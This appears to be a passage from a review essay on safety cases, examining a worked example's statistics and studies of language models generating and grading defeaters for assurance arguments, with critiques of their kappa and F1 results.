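Lee and colleagues include a worked example that does state a limit. In a trial, an AI system replaced one of the two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and a human paired with the AI 2.8% of the time, against a limit of 5%.

The example is less conclusive than it looks. If these percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the difference between them is less than half a bid. Even five inconsistent bids, or 2.5%, would give an upper limit of about 5.2% at 95% confidence, just above what the team allowed. A larger sample might well support the claim. Readers can check this because the limit is stated.

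The 112 studies are mostly journal articles, conference papers and preprints, and a few do not concern AI. Lee and colleagues had to interpret studies that did not use their terms, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias. Their percentages describe what researchers publish about safety cases, which may differ from what companies write for their own use.

### Defeaters written by language models

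Finding defeaters takes time and imagination, and people who have just built an argument are badly placed to find its flaws, so researchers have tried using language models to help. An early experiment, *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on the claims from two assurance cases. One case covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams (61 claims, 103 known defeaters), and the other covered a drone's battery (six claims, 20 known defeaters). The model received one claim at a time, with no examples and no description of the system.

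Two researchers compared the model's answers with the 123 known defeaters. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17. These figures do not measure how many useless suggestions an analyst would have to read, but Gohar and colleagues mention that some suggestions were repetitive or far-fetched.

The 17 misses are more informative than the matches because they show that the model had trouble with defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. Human analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but the model did not produce this defeater.

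The researchers then asked for further doubts about the drone's battery and got five that they had overlooked and considered reasonable:

- a faulty component drains the battery
- an outside emergency forces a longer flight
- the drone misses a waypoint and has to go back
- the drone uses extra power trying to recover a lost GPS signal
- the drone has to keep dodging interference, such as attacking birds

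All five are events that could leave the drone without power, so their subject matter places them with the risks. GPT-3.5 seems to have been better at listing what could go wrong with a machine than at finding flaws in an argument about it. Current models are far more capable, and this experiment cannot show whether they have the same weakness.

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Lehman (2025), noticed the same mixture across the field in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, which surveyed 14 works, including six that proposed using LLMs to generate defeaters. They point out that published defeaters are sometimes failure conditions, such as a loss of power, and ask whether the search for defeaters is meant to add to hazard analysis or replace it. If engineers have already listed a power failure in the hazard log, an LLM that generates it again as a defeater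 adds nothing, even though a researcher may score it as a match.

Graydon and Lehman concluded that existing studies had not shown that the method works. The models might have been repeating examples from their training data, and the test cases were small compared with real ones. They also suggested that researchers test a simpler alternative, a printed checklist of common defeater patterns. If a model has learned those patterns, the checklist might help a human analyst just as much.

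More recently, *LLMs as Judges* (2025) examined the use of models to review assurance cases, a task it describes as unexplored in earlier research. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) tried to automate the marking of individual defeaters. They used 172 defeaters that Viger and colleagues had generated with GPT-4, 75 about a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 about the collider. Each defeater was supposed to state what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. Two human reviewers had marked each part 0 (missing or unsuitable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable).

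The reviewers often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For the "why" part of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers gave the same mark in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57%, so kappa was −0.02. The highest of the six values was 0.44, for the "where" part of the same defeaters. Kappa slightly understates the reviewers' agreement on the "why" part, because both gave top marks to at least two-thirds of the reasons, which makes agreement by chance very likely, but they still differed on 33 of the 75.

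Rohlinger and colleagues trained a classifier mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had marked alike, and tested it on those they had marked differently. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where F1 combines two measures of accuracy and has a maximum of 1. However, this score appears to count a match with either reviewer as correct, which makes a high score easy to achieve. The published figures for the 42 cruise control defeaters in the test imply that giving all of them the top mark would have matched at least one reviewer 40 times. The classifier gave the top mark to 40 of the 42, and its agreement with each reviewer separately was close to chance.

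The marks also don't depend on whether a defeater is a risk or a doubt, and GPT-4 produced both. One defeater for the collider is that the system relies entirely on one monitor to detect dangerous beam loss, and could fail if the monitor did. That is a risk, and a second monitor would reduce it. One defeater for the cruise control is that nobody has analysed how its radar and machine-learning system works internally, so its failures may be unpredictable. That is mainly a doubt about what the developers know. Both defeaters have the same three-part form, and a reviewer could give either full marks, so somebody would still have to sort them before deciding who should deal with each.
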